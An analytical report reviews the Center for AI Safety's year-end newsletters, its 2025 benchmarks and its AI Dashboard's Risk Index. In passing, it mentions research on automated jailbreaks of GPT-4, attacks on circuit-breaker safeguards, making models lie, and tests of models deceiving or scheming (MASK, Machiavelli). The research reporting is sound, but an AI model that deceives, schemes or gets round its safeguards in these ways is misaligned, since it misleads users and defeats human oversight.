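# The Center for AI Safety's year in review: the 2023 and 2024 issues, and the missing one for 2025

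## What the newsletter published at the end of 2025

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. In both 2023 and 2024, it devoted a December issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (AISN) to a review of its own year: *AISN #28* (21 December 2023) and *AISN #45* (19 December 2024). The newsletter's public record contains no such issue for 2025. Both December 2025 issues, *AI Safety Newsletter #66* and *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, covered the news, as did #68 in February 2026. Readers therefore have to use other evidence to assess how CAIS did in 2025. The two earlier reviews are the obvious basis for comparison because CAIS itself chose what to count and what to promise in them.

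Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Berkeley, directs CAIS. Elon Musk's company xAI appointed him its safety adviser in 2023, with a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a short biography on a Singapore government website. CAIS drew wide attention that year with a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. More than 700 researchers and public figures have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.

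CAIS reports its work under the same three headings in both reviews and on its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*. Research covers technical papers on AI models and more philosophical ones on where the risks come from. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety research or equipping them for it, with courses, prizes, workshops and a compute cluster (shared computers that CAIS lends to researchers free of charge). Advocacy means advising governments and informing the public. In 2024 CAIS launched a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, for the political part of its advocacy. The Fund works on bills and budgets in Congress and in California, and CAIS included this work in its 2024 review.

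CAIS has published the newsletter since 2023 for readers without a technical background. It had more than 24,000 subscribers by December 2024. An ordinary issue has two or three news stories followed by a list of shorter items, and a narrator reads most issues aloud for a podcast. The year-in-review issues are easy to recognize. CAIS calls each one a "special-edition newsletter", leaves out the news, thanks its readers, describes its projects under separate headings, gives its plans for the coming year under "Looking Ahead", and ends by asking for donations.

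### How to check that the issue is missing

The newsletter's site map, a file that gives search engines the address of every post, lists 22 posts for 2025 in the copy online in May 2026. They run from #46 in January to #67 in December. The addresses contain the opening words of the titles, and these concern subjects such as a Senate vote, a European publication or a new OpenAI model. None resembles the addresses of the 2023 and 2024 reviews, #28 and #45, which both include "center for ai safety" and the year under review.

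The issue numbers in the newsletter's web addresses are irregular in two places. An April 2025 post about an open letter has no number in its address, but its place in the list makes it #53. No address has the number 64 because CAIS used 63 twice, for the September issue on a California AI bill and again for the October issue on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what a well-educated person can). Play Podcasts' *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), an outside directory's page for the narrated version, shows the same double 63. The October issue is #64 by position, so the missing number is not evidence of a lost year-in-review issue.

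The site map gives the date each post was last changed, which may differ from the date CAIS published it. Thirty-one issues from 2023 and the first half of 2024 are dated 3 March 2025, presumably because CAIS changed them all at once. A reader who sorted the posts by this date would find 53 issues in 2025 instead of 22. Issue #68 is dated 4 March 2026, a month after it went out.

The field is still useful because a post must have appeared on or before its last-change date. Issues #28 and #45 were not part of the mass change of March 2025 and kept their December dates, so both reviews were certainly out within a week of Christmas. A reader would have expected the 2025 review at the same time of year.

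The feed, the file from which reading apps pick up new posts, is the better record of actual publication times. In the feed of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), #67 is time-stamped 17 December 2025, 19:32 GMT, and the next entry is #68, dated 2 February 2026. Play Podcasts lists the same two dates for the narrated episodes. The 47-day gap is long for a newsletter that usually comes out about every two weeks, but there had also been a winter pause a year earlier, when about five weeks passed between #45 and #46, according to the site map.

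CAIS is unlikely to have published a review in those weeks and then taken it down. A site map or feed can't rule this out alone, because it contains only what is online when someone copies it. But both earlier reviews were numbered in the ordinary series, so a withdrawn third one would have left a gap between #67 and #68 unless CAIS had renumbered the later issues. The podcast directory also has no extra episode from those weeks.

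None of the newsletter's listed 2026 issues is titled as a late review of 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the 2026 titles from #68 to #85, and the front page of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) adds #86, of 24 November. The titles concern topics such as cyberattacks, new models, the Pope's encyclical on AI and the US midterm elections.

A few paragraphs looking back on the year could still appear under a headline about something else, most likely in the first issues of the new year. Play Podcasts has a timed outline of each episode, and the outlines of #68 to #71, which take the newsletter into April 2026, list nothing about CAIS's previous year. Issue #68 covers Moltbook (a social network for AI agents), a Pentagon strategy for adopting AI quickly, and mathematical problems that researchers had solved with AI. The closest thing to institutional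 news in these early issues is job advertisements and a call for fellowship applications.

Any reader can check this in a few minutes. The Center for AI Safety's index page for the newsletter lists the posts by year, from 2023 to 2026.

### What #66 and #67 contain

CAIS sent out issue #66 on 2 December 2025. It was Giving Tuesday, the Tuesday after Thanksgiving when American charities ask for donations, and a two-sentence request for money came before any of the stories. CAIS wrote that it was raising support to expand its research and public education, and it invited readers who had "found value" in the newsletter or its other work to contribute. It did not tell them what it had done that year. In 2023 and 2024, the request had come at the end of the review, after several pages on what earlier donations had helped to produce.

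The rest of #66 is a normal issue. CAIS announced its AI Dashboard, a public scoreboard that ranks AI models on ability and risk, and used it to compare two newly released models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first for ability but ninth for safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second for ability and first for safety.

The main political story was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under a leaked draft executive order, President Trump would direct federal agencies to act against state AI laws, and some members of Congress were trying to attach a similar measure to the annual defence spending bill. CAIS cited a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies in which 57% of voters opposed putting preemption into that bill and 19% supported it. More than 200 lawmakers had urged congressional leaders to drop the measure.

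Issue #67, two weeks later, leads with the same story. By then Trump had signed an executive order, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had confirmed that preemption was out of the defence bill. The Center for AI Safety explained that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, so Trump had told his agencies to act against them indirectly. The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to name states with offending laws and declare them ineligible for federal broadband money. White House advisers were to draft a national AI law that would override conflicting state rules but leave some areas, such as child safety, to the states.

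The rest of the issue covered chip exports to China and two new AI models. The US government had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers there, with a 25% fee on each sale. The H200 has about six times the processing power of the H20, the deliberately weakened chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released v3.2, and CAIS again used its own dashboard scores to compare them. GPT-5.2 ranked third for safety among the leading models, and DeepSeek's model did badly on all but one of the risk tests.

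Issue #67 has one retrospective passage, a gloomy assessment of the year's state AI laws. It covers the legislatures and the AI industry but not what CAIS or the Action Fund did that year, even though the Fund exists to work on such laws.

The newsletter covered CAIS's own projects during 2025, but one at a time, as each came out. These included the dashboard, the definition of AGI in mid-October and, at the end of that month, the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can complete paid freelance work. A reader could assemble a partial review from such items. It would lean heavily towards launches, which are news, and away from the kind of figures the earlier reviews supplied, such as the number of researchers who used the compute cluster in a given year.

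### Where a review of 2025 might still exist

CAIS has also reported on whole years in its impact reports. In early June 2026, the menu of its main website listed a "2024 Impact Report" and a "2023 Impact Report" but none for 2025. A copy of the site from two days earlier had the same menu. This is decent evidence that CAIS had not published a 2025 impact report by then, since visitors would look for one in the menu, but a report could have followed later in the year or could be on the site without a menu link.

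Later copies of the site do not settle whether the Center for AI Safety published an impact report for 2025. In mid-November 2026 its home page lists courses, fellowships and recent papers, several of them from 2025, but no impact report for any year, so the absence of one for 2025 means little. The donation page explains in general terms what a gift pays for and gives no figures for any year.

The checks described here would miss some kinds of document. CAIS may have written privately to its donors or emailed part of its mailing list, and neither would necessarily leave a public trace. The Action Fund could have published its own review. CAIS also has a blog and a more technical publication, the *ML Safety Newsletter*, although it used neither for the reviews of 2023 and 2024. The evidence is fairly firm that the year-in-review issues stopped after #45 and that CAIS's website had no 2025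 impact report in its menu by June 2026, but it does not rule out a 2025 review elsewhere.

CAIS is not known to have given a reason for the missing 2025 review. One possible reason is that the newsletter was changing staff. In September 2025 its writer, Corin, announced plans to leave for law school, and CAIS advertised for a replacement; in February 2026 it was looking for an editor. But #67 came out under Nick Stockton's byline in mid-December, about when a review would have been due, so someone was available to write one. CAIS may equally have decided that the format was not worth the effort, or may simply not have got around to it.

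## What the 2023 and 2024 reviews reported and promised

In the latest year-in-review issue, from December 2024, the Center for AI Safety described about a dozen projects and gave figures for most of them.

### The review of 2024

CAIS listed six research projects, several of them about preventing misuse of AI models. Circuit breakers are a training method that interrupts a model when it begins to produce dangerous output. CAIS reported that contestants in a prize competition needed 20,000 attempts to get past them. A second method was meant to keep safeguards in place on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. CAIS had also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions for scoring AI models. WMDP uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions to gauge a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and HarmBench is a standard way to compare automated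 attacks on a model's safeguards. The "Safetywashing" paper criticised the field's safety benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with more than 1,200 contributors, was unfinished. NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, had accepted papers on four of the six projects.

The Action Fund did most of the advocacy. It held a launch event in Washington in July, where a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman spoke. It also organised a letter in which more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of NIST, the federal standards agency. CAIS credited the Fund with winning $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, by organising a separate letter from members of Congress. It is hard to know how much of that money Congress would have approved anyway.

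Field-building had the most entries, including the compute cluster, a textbook, a course and SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. 120 researchers had registered for the competition. CAIS also ran a NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents, accepting 34 of the 51 papers submitted. In August it brought together 20 people, including 14 professors who specialise in hardware security, to discuss compute governance, or controlling AI through the chips it runs on.

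Most of these are outputs, which are things an organisation produces. Outcomes are the changes that result from them. The HarmBench paper is an output. CAIS also reported an outcome, that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes had relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. If a claim would still be true had nobody outside CAIS noticed the work, it describes an output.

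The outcome is better evidence here because the institutes had no obvious reason to use a poor tool as a favour to CAIS, and they could contradict the claim if it were wrong. A reader would still want to know whether the tests found anything or changed how Anthropic released the model.

### The 2023 figures beside those for 2024

In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety made bolder claims about outcomes, mainly because of its statement on extinction risk. CAIS wrote that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the US and the UK. As evidence, it quoted Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who had replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and the White House press secretary, who had answered a question about it. The president of the European Commission had read the whole statement aloud in a speech. These responses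 are good evidence that leaders noticed the statement, but weaker evidence that they changed their minds. CAIS also advised the British team preparing the science side of the UK's AI Safety Summit, and helped start a $20 million fund for AI safety research at the National Science Foundation.

The 2023 research included an automatic method for getting past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other chatbots, and a way to make a model lie or tell the truth by altering its internal workings. It also included more conceptual work than the 2024 research, such as a paper arguing that natural selection will favour selfish AIs.

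Four figures appear in some form in both reviews.

| | 2023 review | 2024 review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the compute cluster | about 200 | about 350 | Running totals since February 2023 |
| Papers produced with the cluster | 32 | 109, of which 77 new | Running totals, with new papers also given for 2024 |
| Newsletter subscribers | over 7,500 | over 24,000 | Two newsletters in 2023, one in 2024 |
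| Course participants | about 100 | 240 | Different courses |

The cluster figures are the easiest to compare, though the user counts are cumulative. The 350 users include the first 200, so the cluster gained about 150 in 2024, fewer than in its first ten months. New papers more than doubled, from 32 to 77. However, the 2023 count stopped in November, and 32 and 77 add up to exactly the total of 109, so the 77 papers "this year" must include any from the last weeks of 2023 and cover about thirteen months.

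The subscriber figures are less exact. CAIS wrote that readership of this newsletter had tripled during 2024, which implies about 8,000 at the start of the year. That leaves little room for a second newsletter's readers in the 2023 total of "over 7,500", though rounding or overlap between the two readerships might explain it. The growth was certainly large. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a CAIS newsletter issue from autumn 2024, reported that the total had already passed 20,000.

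CAIS's 2023 and 2024 courses were for different audiences, so their figures don't show growth. In 2023 CAIS taught machine learning safety to two groups of students, researchers and engineers. The 2024 course was for people without a technical background. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), it had nine weeks of online group discussion followed by a four-week personal project, and took about five hours a week. CAIS did not report how many people finished either course.

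Attendance at conference socials, which is not in the table, seems to have fallen. About 300 researchers came to each of two socials in 2023, while CAIS estimated "200+" for the 2024 socials, apparently for both together. This may mean little, because one of the two conferences was different in 2024. The only figure CAIS itself compared with the previous year's was its number of subscribers.

CAIS also dropped its survey evidence in 2024. The 2023 review cited a survey of the research groups using the cluster. Of those that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible at its current scale without it, and the other 30% said it sped up their work considerably. This is weak evidence, because CAIS didn't say how many groups replied and people who get free computing have a reason to praise it, but it does address the right question of what would have happened without the cluster.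 In 2024 CAIS again wrote that the research would otherwise have been too expensive, but instead of a survey it gave a citation count of more than 4,000 for all the cluster's papers. Citations show that other researchers noticed the papers, but not whether the research needed CAIS's computers.

### The one acknowledged failure

The only setback CAIS reported in the two reviews was the veto of SB 1047, a California bill, which appears in the 2024 review. State Senator Scott Wiener was the bill's author, and the Action Fund was one of its sponsors, the term in California for outside groups that back a bill.

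*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals, covers only very large models, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm", and the developer had to publish it with sensitive parts removed. Critical harm included mass deaths from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It did not include harm from information the model provided if an ordinary person could easily find that information elsewhere.

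The developer would then have had to assess the finished model and could not have released it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have held companies liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

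Supporters thought these duties were modest. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called them "not onerous" because they largely matched what developers already claimed to do. It added that the shutdown duty covered only models a developer still controlled, so downloaded copies of open models would not contain a kill switch. *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047* (Friedland, 2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the bill because it was concerned about innovation and wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government.

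Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days.

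The objections conflict, since SB 1047 covered too little if small models are as dangerous as large ones, and too much if it burdened harmless uses. Wiener made much the same point in the sponsors' press release, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Both objections do reflect a reasonable worry that the computing power that goes into a model is only a rough guide to the danger it poses. But computing power is easy to measure in advance, and the threshold spared small companies.

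The 2024 review includes very little of this. It mentions the defeat in three words, "While ultimately vetoed", and in the same sentence begins a long list of the bill's supporters, from academics and actors to trade unions. CAIS took the list almost word for word from the press release, but left out the sponsors' description of the veto as a "setback for responsible AI development around the world". The list of coalition members includes "77% of California voters", presumably a poll result, but neither document identifies the poll.

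CAIS had led the autumn issue with the veto, so it was not hiding the news from its readers. That issue quoted Newsom's reasons and reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and other opponents were celebrating. A subscriber who had read it would have known the story by December. Someone who read only the review would learn that the bill had many supporters, but not why it failed.

### Plans that changed without comment

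SB 1047 was too well known to leave out, but smaller changes of plan, such as the textbook's delay, are harder to spot. In December 2023, CAIS expected an academic press to publish *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* "early next year". A year later, it announced that Taylor & Francis had published the book in December 2024, without mentioning the earlier date. A reader would need both reviews to see that the printed book was most of a year late.

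The delay mattered less than that suggests, because CAIS had put the book online for free by spring 2024. In *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, it told subscribers at the end of May that the Taylor & Francis edition would follow "in the next year", and it was still using the same words in the autumn. A version of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) also went up on a public archive of research papers on 1 November. Hendrycks's print edition is dated 2025, which is compatible with a December release because publishers often put the coming year on books that appear late in the year. CAIS didn't mention the free online release in its review either, although doing so would have made the delay look less serious. The omission therefore looks more like carelessness about old plans than concealment.

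The Philosophy Fellowship was one of the main items of 2023, when CAIS hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months and counted 21 papers from them. It is absent from the 2024 review because it had ended on schedule. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) had advertised it for January to August 2023, with a $60,000 grant for each fellow.

However, CAIS had left open the possibility of another round. Its page for the programme, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, let readers sign up for news of "future programs". The page gives eighteen papers instead of 21, but that is probably an earlier count. The fellows had also started two books and a special issue of a journal. The 2024 review would have been the natural place to report what had become of them and to say whether the fellowship would return.

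CAIS also wrote in 2023 that a research agenda from its workshop on law and AI safety would be out soon, and that its projects for 2024 would "enhance international coordination". The 2024 review does not mention the agenda and has no project that is clearly about international coordination. It describes CAIS's advocacy that year as work "in the US". CAIS did better on its other aims for 2024. WMDP fits the promise to reduce biological risks, and HarmBench fits the promise of technical research to support safety standards.

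### How much to ask of a letter to supporters

CAIS never presented these reviews as audits, and readers don't expect a charity's year-end letter to dwell on delays such as a late book. Lists of activities are also normal in the field. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes the "growth, outputs, and new program engagements" of his AI research centre at Berkeley. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* explains that a young organisation's work may take years to have measurable effects, so it can mostly report what it did and why it expects that to help. CAIS also has impact reports for both years, and a newsletter need not repeat everything in them.

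The reviews ask for money, and some donors will decide based on them. In the autumn of 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was advertising a scheme that would match donations dollar for dollar, up to $2 million. When CAIS posted its 2023 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a reader asked for its total spending that year to help judge its cost-effectiveness. Neither review gives that figure, and outside records supply only part of the missing information. The Good Ventures foundation's page *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, but the grant also paid for a workshop and competition prizes, so it does not show the cost of the fellowship alone.

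Even a small organisation can publish a franker review. Nora and Dusan, who ran a summer fellowship at another AI safety group, PIBBSS, in 2023, wrote about it for outsiders who wanted to judge its impact or learn from its mistakes. A CAIS newsletter wouldn't need to be as thorough, but it could add a paragraph or two that gives the organisation's total spending and goes through the previous year's promises one by one.

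### What CAIS promised for 2025

CAIS made five commitments for 2025 in the review of 2024, some much firmer than others:

- It expected results from Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025.
- Also early in the year, it would publish "numerous measurements of the capabilities and safety of AI models". It did not say how many, or of which models.
- It was writing a white paper on the findings of its August workshop on compute governance and aimed to publish it early in the year.
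- It looked forward to working with the incoming Trump administration "to help secure the US from AI risks".
- It planned to continue supporting the growing community of people interested in AI safety.

A reader can check whether CAIS kept the first three promises on time. The other two are so loose that CAIS could hardly fail to keep them, since a few meetings with officials would satisfy the fourth and continuing the newsletter would satisfy the fifth. CAIS also expected 2025 to be its "most productive year yet", but it didn't say how it would measure that, and it set no target for the compute cluster or its courses. It also didn't mention another attempt at a California law, although the Action Fund had promised on the day of the veto to keep "advocating fiercely" for AI safety in the state.

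## Checking the research of 2025

For early 2025, CAIS had promised results from Humanity's Last Exam and "numerous measurements" of what AI models can do and how safe they are. It kept both promises. By the end of April it had helped publish five pieces of research that measured AI models, and it helped publish another four by December. Four of the nine were joint projects with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models.

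- January: Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard academic questions, with Scale AI.
- February: EnigmaEval, a set of long puzzles in text and images, with Scale AI and researchers at MIT.
- February: Utility Engineering, a study of whether models have consistent preferences and what they value, with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley.
- March: MASK, a test of whether models will knowingly give false answers under pressure, with Scale AI.
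- April: the Virology Capabilities Test, practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.
- July: TextQuests, in which models play text-based adventure games.
- October: A Definition of AGI, which includes a way to score how close a model is to it. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus were among the co-authors from outside CAIS.
- October: the Remote Labor Index, 240 real freelance projects, with Scale AI.
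- December: the AI Dashboard, which combines several of these tests with other people's.

The second promise was easy to keep because it was vague. It is harder to judge how good the measurements were and how many were about safety.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024 the best models scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which made it hard to tell them apart. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* as a much harder replacement. They asked specialists around the world for original questions with one clear answer that a web search would not find. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

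Several leading models first tried to answer each question. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions were left. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve these, and then the organisers and a second round of reviewers picked the best. The public test has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The organisers kept a further set private to catch models that had merely learned the public questions.

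The first scores ranged from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for its o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. GPT-4o's score and the 8.0% for OpenAI's o1 were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that these models could answer. They had not used o3-mini to filter questions, so its score is a fairer guide to what models could do at the time.

All these models are now old. Phan and colleagues expected rapid progress and thought a model could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also warned that a high score would not show that a model could do research on its own. *Nature* published the study in January 2026, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

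Rejecting every question that models got right tended to let through questions whose official answers were wrong, because a model that answered one correctly was marked wrong and the question looked hard. The human reviewers could have caught such errors, but they did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI tools for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human experts and its own software. It concluded that the answers to about 29% of them were wrong or misleading according to the published literature, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

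Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. They argued that this standard was too strict, because one reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that settles the matter. Some questions also drew on contributors' own laboratory experience, which an outsider can't easily look up. From a sample of 200 questions, they estimated 15.4% disagreement for the whole public test. They had already been paying people to report errors, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a second version of the exam that they would keep correcting.

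The paper is right that disagreement is not the same as error, but its own figure is still high for an exam with supposedly unambiguous answers. If all the disputed answers were wrong, someone who knew everything would score only about 85%. This hardly mattered when the best model scored 13%, but it makes small differences between strong models hard to interpret.

### The Remote Labor Index

A model that does well on exams may still not produce work that anyone would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out long tasks by themselves, can do paid work. It uses 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of work they had already done. Each project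 consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200, though a few cost over $10,000. The researchers published only ten of the projects, so that developers could not train their models on the rest.

Three human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's, usually for around eleven minutes per project, and the majority decided. To pass, the agent's work had to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because almost everything failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of AI work that had passed,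 which was a better safeguard.

The best agent at release, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Its successes would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Over a third of the deliverables were incomplete (one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes), and 17.6% had corrupted files. The agents did best at audio editing, images such as logos, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

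These numbers went out of date quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported a top score of 16.1% when it covered the update in July 2026. That earlier figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing of Fable 5, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet. The 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the full 240 projects.

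The sixfold rise since October 2025 is real, but it reflects better working conditions for the agents as well as better models. CAIS gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. CAIS allowed $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. CAIS did not publish results for the 2025 agents under these conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the models. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is cleaner, since both had the same tools.

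CAIS also tried to replace the human judges with an AI one, and reported that this did not work. It had tuned the automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge was far too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when people had passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which AI models still do badly. This negative result is useful because human judging is slow and expensive, so other researchers will be tempted to do without it.

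Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correspond to real usefulness. But they say its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much professional work.

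### The Risk Index

The AI Dashboard's risk ranking, called the Risk Index, uses six tests:

- the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how useful a model is to someone asking biology questions that could help with weapons as well as medicine;
- Agent Red Teaming, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards;
- the miscalibration score from Humanity's Last Exam, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right;
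- MASK, on deliberate false answers;
- Machiavelli, on scheming and deception in text-based stories;
- TextQuests Harm, on intentionally harmful actions in adventure games.

The Center for AI Safety averages the six and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In early December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, but that result is now out of date.

Averaging gives all six risks equal weight and allows a good result on one test to make up for a bad result on another. An invented model that scores 80 on the virology questions and 20, 40, 20, 20 and 18 on the other five tests would average 33, slightly better than Opus 4.5. A second invented model that scores 35 on every test would rank below it, but most people worried about a man-made pandemic would prefer the second model, because the first readily answers dangerous questions about viruses.

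Something like this happened within weeks of the launch. GPT-5.2 ranked third for safety but scored 80 on the hazardous virology questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) pointed this out in its own newsletter, and readers can see it in the separate scores, but a ranking makes it easy to look only at the total. CAIS could reduce the danger by showing each model's worst score next to its average.

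### How much of this is about safety?

CAIS had itself given its critics a way to test this work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at CAIS, including Hendrycks, examines whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability, based on twelve ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and reading. They calculated the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the one scale on which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

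They then compared the capability ranking with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high measures little that is new. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

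| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Knowing when one may be wrong | 20.1% (with accuracy on MMLU) |
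| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company can raise its scores on the first four by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". They advised anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. They did not say that benchmarks with a high correlation are useless, and they warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

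The Risk Index does fairly well by this standard. Machiavelli is one of its six tests, and its miscalibration score resembles the calibration error in the table. The index as a whole doesn't seem to reward capability either, since Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for ability and ninth for safety in December 2025, though that is only one model. CAIS's own paper had recommended reporting a correlation, but the December newsletters do not give one for the index.

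The miscalibration score also needs checking, because the low figure in the table comes from a much easier exam. On a very hard exam, the score can improve simply because models get more answers right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer on Humanity's Last Exam but gets only 5% right, a gap of 85 points. If a later version gives the same confidence and gets 50% right, the gap falls to 40 points. The later model would look much safer, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed.

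CAIS had promised measurements of both capability and safety, and the nine projects on the 2025 list cover both but lean towards capability. Humanity's Last Exam, EnigmaEval, A Definition of AGI and the Remote Labor Index mainly measure what models can do, as does the main TextQuests score, which measures progress in the games. MASK and Utility Engineering are about how models behave and what they value, so they belong under safety. The Virology Capabilities Test and the dashboard fall under both. Knowledge of virology is a dangerous capability, and the Risk Index uses the test to check whether models will share it.

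A critic could object that capability tests are not progress on safety, because a model scoring 13% or 50% on an exam makes nobody safer. Benchmarks also give developers a target, so a hard new exam might speed up the race to build stronger models. CAIS's own reasoning strengthens the case against Humanity's Last Exam, because Ren and colleagues classed GPQA, another set of expert-level questions, as a capability benchmark.

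CAIS had already answered this in its 2024 review, where it wrote that once models pass undergraduate level and become useful workers, tracking their abilities "will become vital for enabling effective oversight". Governments can hardly prepare for AI that does people's jobs, or helps someone make a virus, if they don't know how close it is. CAIS also openly presented the exam as a measure of capability, whereas safetywashing means presenting capability as safety.

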